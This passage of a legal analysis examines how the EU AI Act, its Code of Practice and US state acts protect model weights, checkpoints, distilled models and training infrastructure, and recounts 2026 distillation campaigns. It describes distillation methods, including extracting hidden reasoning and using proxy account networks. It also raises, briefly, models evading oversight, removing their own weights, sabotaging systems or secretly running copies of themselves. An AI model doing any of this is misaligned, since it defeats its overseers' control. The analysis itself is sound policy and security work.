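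| Model B (internal use only) | Covered | Covered until launch | Covered, unless a stronger model is downloadable |
| Model C (downloadable) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Once Model C's weights are published, neither the weights clause nor the Code's security commitment protects them against theft or tampering. Neither would apply, for example, if an intruder replaced the official download with an altered version. The AI Act itself might still apply, because Article 55 contains no rule that protection ends when the weights become public, and the Code does not replace the Act. The European Commission could therefore ask whether the company had adequately protected the official copy.

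A leak raises a similar problem. If a thief posted Model B's weights on a public website, the company could argue that its duty to protect them had ended. That argument would not excuse any earlier failure to comply with its framework. Little secrecy would be left to protect, but someone could still tamper with the copy of Model B that the company runs.

The Code's exemption for weaker models depends on what other companies publish. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. Model C does not exempt Model A if Model A is the more capable of the two, as its larger training run suggests. But if a competitor later published a better model, the company could stop applying the Code's security measures to Model A.

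It may be hard to tell which of two models is inferior. A downloadable model might be better than Model A at mathematics and programming but worse at virology, and the Code has no specific test for this comparison. For the related question of whether a new model is as safe as an earlier one, the Code requires the new model to score no higher, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, on tests of both general ability and the particular danger in question. The Code also directs companies to interpret its terms in light of its aim to reduce systemic risk. Both points suggest that Model A should not be exempt if it remains more dangerous than every downloadable model in even one important field. The Code compares single versions of models, so the version of Model A that customers use could be exempt while a more capable internal version is not.

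The exemption makes more sense for theft than for tampering. Model A's customers rely on its answers even when better models are available elsewhere, so an attacker who altered its weights could still harm them. The state acts have no such exemption. Model A remains a frontier model because of the computing used to train it, so on the wide reading the company would still have to cover Model A's weights in its framework after the Code's security measures stopped applying.

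## Deciding whether copies, fine-tuned versions and distilled models are covered

The example developer keeps copies of Model A's weights on its own servers, on a rented cluster and in backups. It has also used the model to make a fine-tuned version and a smaller student model. Stealing any of these could give a thief much of what Model A can do. The laws treat them differently, mostly because of how they count the computing used to train a model derived from another.

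### Exact copies

The state acts do not mention copies, but the weights clause probably covers them. A model weight is a number in a frontier model, and the number is the same on a backup drive as on the main server. Someone who took Model B from a backup would therefore have transferred its weights without permission. But the acts don't require a company to know how many copies it has. If the example developer's framework described careful controls on its main storage but left out its backups, an Attorney General could argue that the framework was incomplete but could not cite a rule about copies.

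The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its duties on those who have trained a frontier model or started to train one. A cloud provider that only rents out chips has done neither, so the act does not require it to protect the weights on its machines. If one of the provider's technicians copied Model B from the rented cluster, the state could enforce the act only against the example developer, and would have to show that the developer had broken its own framework or written an inadequate one.

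The EU Code is much more specific and calls for a secure internal register of every device and location that stores a model's parameters. For Model A, the register would list the servers in the company's data centre, the rented machines and the backups. A company without such a list may not notice that someone has made an extra copy. It also can't be sure when its duty ends. The Code's security measures apply until the parameters are public or the company has securely deleted them, so one forgotten backup of a withdrawn model could keep the duty in force.

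Companies that sign the Code should also control access to every device that stores parameters, with an alert whenever someone copies them to an unmanaged device. The Code does not define "unmanaged", but it normally means equipment that a company's IT staff does not control, such as an employee's own laptop. The rented cluster is a harder case. The example developer can install its own alerts if it administers the machines, but would probably have to negotiate for equivalent controls if the cloud provider administers them.

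Under the encryption rules, the company should keep parameters encrypted whenever it moves them and, as appropriate, whenever it stores them. The encryption should have at least 256-bit security, which makes guessing the key infeasible, and the company should keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores secrets. Software may decrypt the parameters only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, the company should run models using confidential computing, which isolates the data inside the processor so that other software on the machine cannot read it. This is particularly useful on a rented cluster, where the provider's administrators might otherwise be able to read the parameters.

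A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in a report to the AI Office. It can also phase the measures in as its models become more capable.

Some copies exist because of the Code. Companies should give independent evaluators access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lets them do this through an API or by bringing the model to the evaluator's premises. That second version would be especially useful to a thief, so it is important to list it in the register.

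The Code's reporting rule for stolen copies is stricter than the states' rules. Under the Code, a company should send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, even if nobody has died or been injured. The state acts require a death or injury before this kind of incident must be reported.

### Fine-tuned versions

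The state acts add any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer to the original training run. For the fine-tuned version of Model A, the sum is:

3×10^26 + 0.1×10^26 = 3.1×10^26

The result is more than three times the state threshold of 10^26, so the fine-tuned version is a frontier model and its numbers are model weights. Any amount of fine-tuning, even an afternoon on a few chips, would produce a frontier model because Model A already exceeded the threshold.

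Fine-tuning can matter more for a smaller model. Suppose the company trained a base model with 9×10^25 operations and then spent 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model, at 1.05×10^26, would be a frontier model, but the base model would not. The company could store both sets of weights in the same system and owe a duty for only one of them, although a thief with the base model could repeat the reinforcement learning with a seventh of the total computing.

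The sum for each version includes only the operations used to train that version and the models it was built from. If the company made five separate fine-tuned versions of Model A, using 10^25 operations for each, every version would count as 3.1×10^26. If it fine-tuned the same version five times in succession, using 10^25 operations each time, the last would count as 3.5×10^26.

An internal fine-tuned version may have firmer protection than the original. On the narrow reading of "unreleased", the weights clause stops covering Model A when it launches, but it would still cover a fine-tuned version that the company had never launched, even if the two sets of weights were almost identical.

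The EU reaches the same result for the fine-tuned version. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts the computing used to produce any weights that a developer starts from or merges into a new model as part of that model's training. Merging two models of 6×10^24 operations each would therefore produce a model of 1.2×10^25, just above the EU threshold, even though the merging itself takes very little computing. The state acts do not mention merging, but it probably counts as a material modification.

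Under the Code, when companies assess and reduce systemic risk, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A minor version that the example developer made for one customer might fall outside this description on its own. But a thief who stole its weights would get nearly everything in Model A, so the developer could hardly claim to have protected A while leaving that version exposed.

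Outsiders can fine-tune Model C, because its weights are public. Suppose a bank with revenue of more than $500 million downloads it, trains it further on private records and keeps the result to itself. Under the rule above, the bank's version is a frontier model. In California, the bank is still not a frontier developer, because the definition covers someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and the bank used only a little. The Illinois General Assembly text is less clear, because it covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run. Read literally, the text could require the bank to publish a frontier AI framework, which the legislature probably did not intend.

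The EU's rule is clearer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. For Model C, that is 5×10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $110 million at the prices used earlier for Model A. Almost no customer would spend this much, so under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, nobody has a duty to protect most modified versions of Model C.

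### Checkpoint D

Checkpoint D has been trained with 7×10^25 operations, 70% of the state threshold. A "model weight" must be a parameter in a frontier model, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, checkpoint D's parameters are not model weights, so the weights clause does not cover them.

The gap would be short if the run continued normally. If the planned 8×10^26 operations took 100 days at a steady pace, the company would save checkpoint D on about the ninth day, and the run would cross the state threshold halfway through the thirteenth. Every checkpoint saved after that would meet the definition. But checkpoint D would stay at 7×10^25 operations, because a saved file does not change.

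California could argue that checkpoint D is already covered. The act treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can be a frontier model before its training is complete. It would also be strange for an act that protects unreleased weights to exclude a model because it was unfinished. The company would reply that its intentions matter only to the definition of a developer, because the legislature included planned computing there and left it out of the definition of a model. This reply fits the act's wording better, although a court might be reluctant to leave an unfinished flagship model unprotected.

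Checkpoint D would be less useful to a thief than the size of the planned run suggests, because the model is unfinished. Completing the run would take another 7.3×10^26 operations and cost about $1.6 billion. The theft would be most useful to a rival that already had the chips to finish the run, especially if the checkpoint included the optimiser states needed to resume training.

The run passed the EU threshold of 10^25 much earlier, on its second day. The company's duty to notify the Commission began before then, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. The Commission also expects companies to count computing that "will contribute" to a model's capabilities, so a company can't treat a model it plans to make large as a small one during the first days of training.

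A model that passes the threshold is still exempt from the Code's security measures if it is inferior to a downloadable one. Model C had more than twice as much training as checkpoint D, so D may well be exempt. But if the company used its training recipe for the new run and not for Model C, D's 7×10^25 operations would achieve what otherwise takes 2.1×10^26, and D might already be the better model. Even if D is exempt, the exemption would probably end as the run continued. A company that waited until then to set up its security would have to do so in the middle of an expensive run, so it makes more sense to have the measures in place from the start.

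### Student model S

The company trained student model S on Model A's answers, using 4×10^25 operations, or 40% of the state threshold. The state acts add earlier computing only when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". The company did not modify Model A, because training S produced a separate set of weights and left A's unchanged. The 3×10^26 operations used to train A therefore do not count towards S, so S stays below the threshold and the weights clause does not cover it.

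S's weights would be covered if the company had instead made S by removing part of Model A and retraining the rest on A's answers. S would then be a modified version of A, with a total of 3.4×10^26 operations, even though the two versions of S might be the same size and perform equally well. The first version of New York's act had a rule for some distilled models, and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, had a category for derivatives, but none of the current state acts has either.

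Model A also used computing power to generate the answers that S learned from. The state acts don't specify whether this counts as computing power used to train S, but the Commission's guidelines address the question directly.

| Computing used for | State acts | Commission's 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model whose weights the developer modifies | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic training data that stays private | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded data |
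| Writing synthetic training data that is public | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Experiments whose only benefit is what staff learn | Not mentioned | Does not count |

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the number of operations used to train a common type of model: 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. If Model A has one trillion weights and trained on 50 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3×10^26 operations. Producing text takes about a third as many operations per token as training, because the model runs forwards without adjusting its weights. Model A would therefore use about 2×10^12 operations to write one token.

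Suppose Model A generated 10 trillion tokens of answers and the company kept the best tenth to train S. The Commission counts all 10 trillion, because the company had to produce the whole set to find the best part. Generating them adds 2×10^25 operations, which brings S to 6×10^25. That is six times the EU threshold, though S's own training had already exceeded it. Even if the states adopted the Commission's method, S would not reach their threshold unless Model A generated about 30 trillion tokens.

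For smaller student models, the method can determine whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. If 8×10^24 operations went into training a model and another 4×10^24 into its private synthetic data, the total would be 1.2×10^25, which is above the threshold. If the company published the data, the total for the same model would fall to 8×10^24, below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

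S may still be exempt from the Code's security measures if Model C is better. The amount of training is a poor guide to whether Model C is better, because a student model can acquire abilities from its teacher that would have taken a lot of training to develop independently.

### How outsiders copy a model through its API

A competitor can use the same technique on Model A without the company's permission. It opens accounts, asks the model many questions in a field such as programming, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to predict those answers, much as pre-training teaches a model to predict ordinary text. After enough examples, the student gives answers similar to Model A's, even to questions neither model has seen before.

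The teacher's reasoning can be more useful than its answer alone, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Developers therefore often hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary. Outsiders try to get around this by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the visible answer. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades in reinforcement learning, or have it create practice tasks for the student.

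Distilling Model A through its API does not transfer its weights, which stay on the company's servers. The student model starts with its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement, and training adjusts them to produce similar answers. They do not have to match Model A's weights, and in a much smaller model they could not. The weights clause therefore does not cover distillation, even on the wide reading of "unreleased". A competitor could collect millions of answers from Model A without the example developer breaching its duty to protect the weights.

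### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, three American developers described distillation of their models by outsiders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's main family of models. The attackers instructed the model to write its internal reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google believes they aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google attributes such attacks to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on its models from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

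OpenAI set out its accusations in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, the same day as Google's report. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically. The quoted passages do not give the number of accounts or exchanges.

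In the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's stated basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
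| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, the service replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was in progress. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

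These accounts come from the companies' competitors, and none of the three developers has published the logs behind them for others to check. Just Security argues that OpenAI's disclosure supports Anthropic's, since both describe DeepSeek using intermediaries to collect outputs. This makes the claims more credible, but both companies have a commercial interest, and Anthropic used its post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Reuters asked DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, about OpenAI's memo but got no immediate reply, according to The News.

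The allegations have also become broader as people have repeated them. Google's report attributes distillation attacks to companies and researchers around the world, but Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited it when telling a House committee in April 2026 that Google was among the American companies that had accused Chinese companies of distillation.

It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 150 million tokens, or about 0.0005% of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V4 models. This comparison understates the value of the exchanges, because good examples for the later stages of training are worth far more per token than ordinary web pages. Even so, a collection this small probably doesn't explain most of DeepSeek's ability. MiniMax's alleged total is nearly 90 times larger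 and could have made much more difference. Anthropic also says that proxy services mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which makes it harder to count the exchanges that a competitor used for training.

### What the EU Code requires against distillation

One seemingly relevant measure in the Code is that companies should strengthen the interfaces that have access to a model's parameters, to reduce the risk that someone extracts them. One method is "output rate limiting", which caps how much data can leave in a given time. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 27 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing.

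The same cap would do little against distillation. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could exceed in a few weeks. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, all 16 million exchanges would be roughly 64 gigabytes of text, about 4% of the size of those weights. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also block many ordinary customers. Because the measure's stated objective is to protect parameters, a company could comply with it without trying to prevent distillation.

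The Commission could find broader support elsewhere. The Code's security commitment covers systemic risks from "unauthorised access", and someone who uses a false identity to avoid a ban arguably gains access without authorisation. The Commission's FAQ also describes the purpose of cybersecurity under the AI Act as preventing "theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction", and misuse is broader than theft. But the Code's specific security measures concern networks, devices, staff and parameters, so it would be difficult to fine a company for failing to stop paying customers from saving its model's answers.

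The Code's monitoring provisions fit distillation better. Companies should monitor their models after launch, and one method the Code suggests is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any incidents that follow. Large-scale distillation usually breaches a developer's terms of service. If a student model later spread without its teacher's safeguards and someone used it to cause serious harm, this information would be relevant to the teacher's systemic risk, but the Code does not require the company to prevent distillation.

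Developers have strong reasons to act without a legal duty. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect distillation, tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often exploit, and shared technical evidence with other developers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also stopped users from editing a conversation's history, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. These controls apply only to a developer's own service. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

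### How the US government has responded

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo on industrial-scale distillation that singled out China, according to ASIS International. He warned that distillers could produce models that appeared to match American ones on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately remove security protections.

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, one of several responses to distillation attacks that Congress has considered. One sponsor argued that the attacks reward stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to start working with companies within 180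 days on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for preventing them (The Korea Times, 2026, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*). A definition is needed because developers routinely distil their own models, and some sell tools for doing so.

Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets foreign companies. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. She also called on the government to put Chinese developers involved in distillation on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. According to Zhou, the government had taken no such action over distillation by mid-October.

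On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on China. It concludes that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models and recommends, among other things, penalising those responsible. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. They were concerned that American data-labelling companies were supplying training data to Chinese developers, which API controls would not prevent.

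These proposals would punish the copier, restrict the resulting models or offer developers advice. None would add model outputs to the assets that a developer must protect. The NIST standards could still affect developers indirectly, because the state acts require a framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards and industry best practices. If NIST published a standard on distillation and the example developer adopted it in its framework, the developer would have to comply with it, even though the weights clause does not cover Model A's answers to its customers.

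## Finding what the laws require for training and serving infrastructure

An attacker who targets a developer's training and serving infrastructure can do serious harm without stealing a model, for example by spoiling a training run, using the company's chips for their own work, or cutting customers off from the service. For the example developer, this infrastructure is the data centre it owns and the cluster it rents. Of the four laws, only the AI Act names infrastructure as something to protect.

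### Reading "the physical infrastructure of the model"

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, which the legal study *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes in full, requires adequate cybersecurity protection for a model with systemic risk and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act as first adopted, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2024/1689 (EU Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2024), defines 68 terms, including "critical infrastructure" but not "physical infrastructure" or "cybersecurity".

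"Physical" clearly covers chips, servers, storage drives, cables and the building around them. Networks are partly physical, because the switches are equipment but the rules for which traffic may pass are software. Orchestration software, which assigns jobs to chips and restarts them when they fail, is not physical, and neither is the program on an inference server that loads Model A's weights and answers customers' requests.

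A developer could therefore argue that the phrase does not cover its software, because the legislature knew a wider term and chose a narrower one for general-purpose models. Recital 76, which concerns the separate category of high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment), refers to "the underlying ICT infrastructure", as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out. ICT, or information and communications technology, normally includes software.

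This argument has little practical value, because the cybersecurity of hardware depends largely on software. Locking the room that holds a chip achieves little if anyone can send the chip jobs over the network. Much of the same software also handles the weights, and Article 55 protects the model separately. The developer would therefore have to secure its orchestration software to protect the chips and the model, even if the software itself is not a protected object. Whether the software is protected in its own right would matter mainly if someone copied the orchestration code and did nothing else.

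The words "of the model" link the equipment to a model, regardless of who owns the equipment. The machines that run Model A for customers are clearly included. A cluster that staff use only to try out small models is probably not included, unless an intruder could reach Model A from it. Developers often move chips from one job to another, so it would be difficult to apply the duty to some machines and not to others nearby.

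### Who owes the duty for a rented cluster

Article 55 applies to providers. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The cloud company that rents chips to the example developer has done neither for Model A. The example developer therefore owes the duty for the building that houses the chips, even though it does not control who can enter.

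The EU Code is slightly less clear. Companies that sign it commit to protecting "their models and their physical infrastructure". ASIS International summarises this as the providers' own infrastructure, but the second "their" can just as well refer to the models, which would match the Act. The narrower reading would also let a developer avoid the duty by leasing its chips instead of buying them. In any case, the Code cannot reduce what the Act requires.

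The developer can meet the duty partly by contract, for example by requiring the cloud company to restrict entry, install security updates, report break-ins and accept inspections. If the cloud company refuses inspections, the developer could rely more on confidential computing, which would help keep the weights secret but would not stop a technician from switching the machines off.

The Code also calls for background checks on "employees and contractors" who could read or alter unreleased parameters, or the systems that control access to them. The cloud company is a contractor, but it is unclear whether the checks extend to its technicians. If a technician removed a storage drive from the rented cluster, the Commission could ask the example developer whether its arrangements had been adequate. It could not fine the cloud company under Article 55 unless the company was also a provider and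 the failure concerned its own model.

### Whether the duty begins before launch

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before their providers place them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Taken literally, these provisions mean a cluster used only to train checkpoint D is not yet the infrastructure of a regulated model. A developer that had not signed the Code could claim that Article 55 did not require it to protect the cluster until launch.

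There are good objections to this claim. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission of large models before training is complete, so it already regulates some activity before launch. A security duty that began only at launch would also fail to protect the weights from theft during training. Signatories to the EU AI Office's Code commit to protecting models and infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on the market. But the Code is voluntary, and a court that accepted these objections would have to explain why the plain words of Article 2(8) did not apply.

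The example developer serves Model A from its own data centre, so that building needs adequate protection whatever else the developer does there. It is less clear whether the laws require protection for a building that a company uses only to train its next model.

### What the EU Code's security measures protect

When the Code's Safety and Security chapter appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Appendix 4 of the chapter lists the security measures, pairing each objective with at least one way to achieve it. The entries below are the most relevant to infrastructure.

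| Measure in Appendix 4 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Strong login and network controls | Everything on the company's network |
| Filtering of suspicious email, and rules on removable media such as USB drives | Everything on the company's network |
| Regular software updates | Everything on the company's network |
| Restricted entry to data centres, with regular inspections | Parameters stored on the machines inside |
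| Trusted execution environments (isolated areas inside a processor) | Parameters in use |
| Security review of software with access to parameters | Parameters in use |
| Sandboxes around models | Parameters, against removal by the model itself |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | The training run and the model's later use |
| Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Everything on the company's network |

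The network controls include 802.1X, a standard that makes a device identify itself before it can join a network, and "zero trust" architecture, which checks every request even if it comes from inside the company. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and guests need a separate network. These measures would make it harder to sabotage a training run or steal a model.

But most of the appendix treats infrastructure as a route to the weights. Its first four parts contain 18 entries, and the fifth covers testing and monitoring the company's defences. Of the 18 entries, eleven mention model parameters and another is meant to stop a model from removing its own parameters. Five are general, and only one mentions the training process.

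Under the entry on data centres, for example, companies should admit only the staff they need and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices, but the stated objective is to prevent physical access to "systems hosting model parameters". An electricity substation or cooling plant hosts no parameters, so someone could stop checkpoint D's training run by disabling the cooling, without entering a room the entry is designed to protect.

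The entry on software is similarly limited to interfaces with access to parameters. A security team should thoroughly review these interfaces, or the company should run automated reviews at least as strict as the strictest it uses for other sensitive code. The program that loads Model A's weights clearly needs such a review. A scheduler that only tracks which chips are free might not, because it never handles the weights. Leaving it out would still be unwise, since an intruder who controlled the scheduler could start a job that handles them.

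The sandbox barriers that keep a model from removing its own weights also make it harder for the model to interfere with the machines around it. The part of the appendix that contains this entry covers insider threats, expressly including "sabotage carried out by models".

### Indirect duties in the state acts

The state acts do not mention data centres, chips or networks. Their duties apply to this infrastructure only to the extent that a large developer's frontier AI framework covers it.

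The clause on weights is the most direct source of requirements for infrastructure. A company cannot secure Model B's weights without securing the machines that hold them, so any serious account of its practices will describe some of those machines. If the company commits in its framework to guards and entry logs at the data centre, it has to provide them, and from 2028 the Illinois auditor could ask to see the logs. The acts do not clearly require anything more for the building if the framework describes only encryption and staff permissions.

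A framework must also describe how the company applies safeguards against catastrophic risk, and some of these safeguards run on serving infrastructure. Suppose the example developer promises that every request to Model A will pass through a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons. An engineer who routes some traffic around the classifier to make the service faster would put the company in breach, even though nobody has touched Model A's weights. The promise gives the company a legal reason to control changes to its serving software.

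The third route is the item on internal use, which includes the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. For Model B, the company would probably describe sandboxes, monitoring and limits on network traffic, all of which are features of its infrastructure.

The last two routes apply only to catastrophic risks. All three depend on how much detail the company chooses to give, although New York leaves it somewhat less freedom by requiring it to describe each matter "in detail".

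### Sabotage of a training run

Suppose an intruder breaks into the rented cluster on the eighth day of the run that produces checkpoint D and alters the program that supplies the training data, so that the model trains on corrupted examples. The company notices ten days later. At the prices used earlier, the full run costs about $1.8 billion, or $18 million a day, so going back to the last good checkpoint would waste about $180 million of computing. If the intruder had also deleted the earlier checkpoints, the company would have to start again.

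The state acts would probably not apply at first, because the model has not yet passed 10^26 operations and its parameters are not "model weights" on a literal reading. After the thirteenth day, a state could argue that the intruder was causing unauthorised modification, because the company never authorised the altered program, even though its own computers would be making the changes. A state would have a weaker argument if the company had unknowingly collected poisoned web pages and trained on them as planned. The argument about the intruder would still fail if the company followed an adequate framework and the intruder got in anyway.

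The financial loss would not by itself be a catastrophic risk under the state acts, even if it exceeded $1 billion. The definition covers damage from incidents in which a frontier model does something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack, but here the model was itself damaged. This could change if the intruder had trained the model to help with such an attack later.

In the EU, it is unclear whether Article 55 is meant to prevent sabotage. Two papers describe its purpose differently, and neither has legal authority. *Regulating AI Agents* describes it as a duty to protect models from "unauthorized access, release, or theft", wording that closely follows the Code. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) describes the purpose as preventing unauthorised access, "manipulation, or compromise". The second description includes sabotage and is closer to the wording of the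 Article, which does not mention theft. Cybersecurity also ordinarily means keeping systems intact and working, as well as keeping their contents secret.

The objective of the Code's one entry on sabotage is to reduce the risk of "sabotage to model training and use", but the only measure listed is to check training data for indications of tampering. Checking the stored data could miss the tampering in this example, because the intruder corrupted the data on its way to the model. It would also miss a changed learning rate or a deleted checkpoint.

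The Commission could reply that the listed measures are only a minimum. Signatories must implement appropriate measures "including" those in Appendix 4, and the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list. The company could answer that the whole security commitment concerns risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. That argument would not help the company here, because the intruder had no right to be on the cluster. It would be stronger if the saboteur were an engineer with permission to edit the program, although the Code's provisions on insider threats would still count against the company.

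Another problem is that the Code's exemption for weaker models may cover checkpoint D early in the run. A saboteur cares about what the model will become, and damage done in the first week can spoil the rest of the run.

It is also unclear whether the company would have to report the sabotage. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies when the involvement of the company's model has directly or indirectly led to the breach. When a human intruder corrupts an unfinished model, the model has not led to the breach.

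Article 15(5) of the AI Act explicitly addresses this kind of attack, but only for high-risk AI systems. It calls, where appropriate, for measures against data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training data, and model poisoning, which is manipulation of ready-made components used in training. A company that built a recruitment system on Model A might have to consider whether someone had tampered with the model, and could ask the example developer how it protects its training runs. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act's rules for high-risk systems work well only if the model's provider discloses the relevant information.

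### Theft of computing time

An intruder might use the company's chips and ignore its models. Suppose they secretly take over 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is worth about $1.4 million. The company might not notice, because this is 0.2% of the chip-hours that went into Model A, but it is enough to train a model using about eleven times as many operations as were used to train EngGPT2.

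The weights clause would not apply, because the intruder neither altered nor moved any weights. The rest of the framework would be relevant only if the stolen computing could contribute to a catastrophe. It might if one of the company's own models was using spare chips to run copies of itself without the staff's knowledge. The item on internal use would then apply more clearly than it would to a human intruder mining cryptocurrency.

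An outsider controlled the chips for a month. If those chips normally serve Model A, they are part of its physical infrastructure. The AI Act mentions infrastructure, so on the ordinary meaning of the words, the Commission could ask whether the chips were adequately protected, even though the model itself was unharmed.

A company that relied on the Code would have a partial defence, because the Code's security commitment concerns systemic risk and mining cryptocurrency creates very little. But the Code lists "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" as a possible source of systemic risk, separately from vulnerability to theft of the model. It also calls for intrusion detection on all networks and devices. An intruder who can run any program on 1,000 serving chips may be close to the weights, so the company would have difficulty showing that the weakness was harmless.

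### A service outage

Outages are the clearest gap in what the laws cover. Suppose attackers flood Model A's servers with traffic and customers cannot use it for a day. The company would lose about $5.5 million if all its revenue came from the service. The weights clause does not apply because no weights have changed or moved, and the framework's other items would matter only if the outage created a catastrophic risk.

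Article 55 might apply, since keeping a system available is a normal part of cybersecurity. Applying it to an accidental power failure would be harder, because there is no attack. The first four parts of Appendix 4 do not call for spare capacity, backup power or a second site. The fifth calls for a security team to handle incidents and recover from them, but it covers malicious activity.

An outage could also seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on Model A to manage its network. The Act counts a "serious and irreversible disruption" of such infrastructure as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly causes it, and the Code gives a company two days to report such an incident if its model was involved. But the disruption would usually end when the service returned, so it would rarely be irreversible.

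The Act's rules on critical infrastructure can also apply to data centres. Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* explains that an AI system may be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and that this vague wording could cover all AI systems related to data-centre security. An example might be a system that controls fire suppression. These rules are separate from Article 55, which concerns the model housed in the data centre.

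### What NIS2 adds

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers many essential services, including cloud computing and data centres. Member states put it into effect through their own laws. Article 21(2) sets minimum measures for managing cybersecurity risk. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) describes these measures as following existing best practice. They include handling incidents, securing the supply chain, and keeping services running through backups and disaster recovery, so NIS2 addresses outages more directly than the Code does.

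NIS2 also places duties on companies that Article 55 does not cover. If the cloud company offers its services in the EU, it likely has its own duty to manage risks to the rented cluster, whatever its contract with the example developer says. That duty would partly protect the run that produces checkpoint D, although NIS2 has no special rules for AI training.

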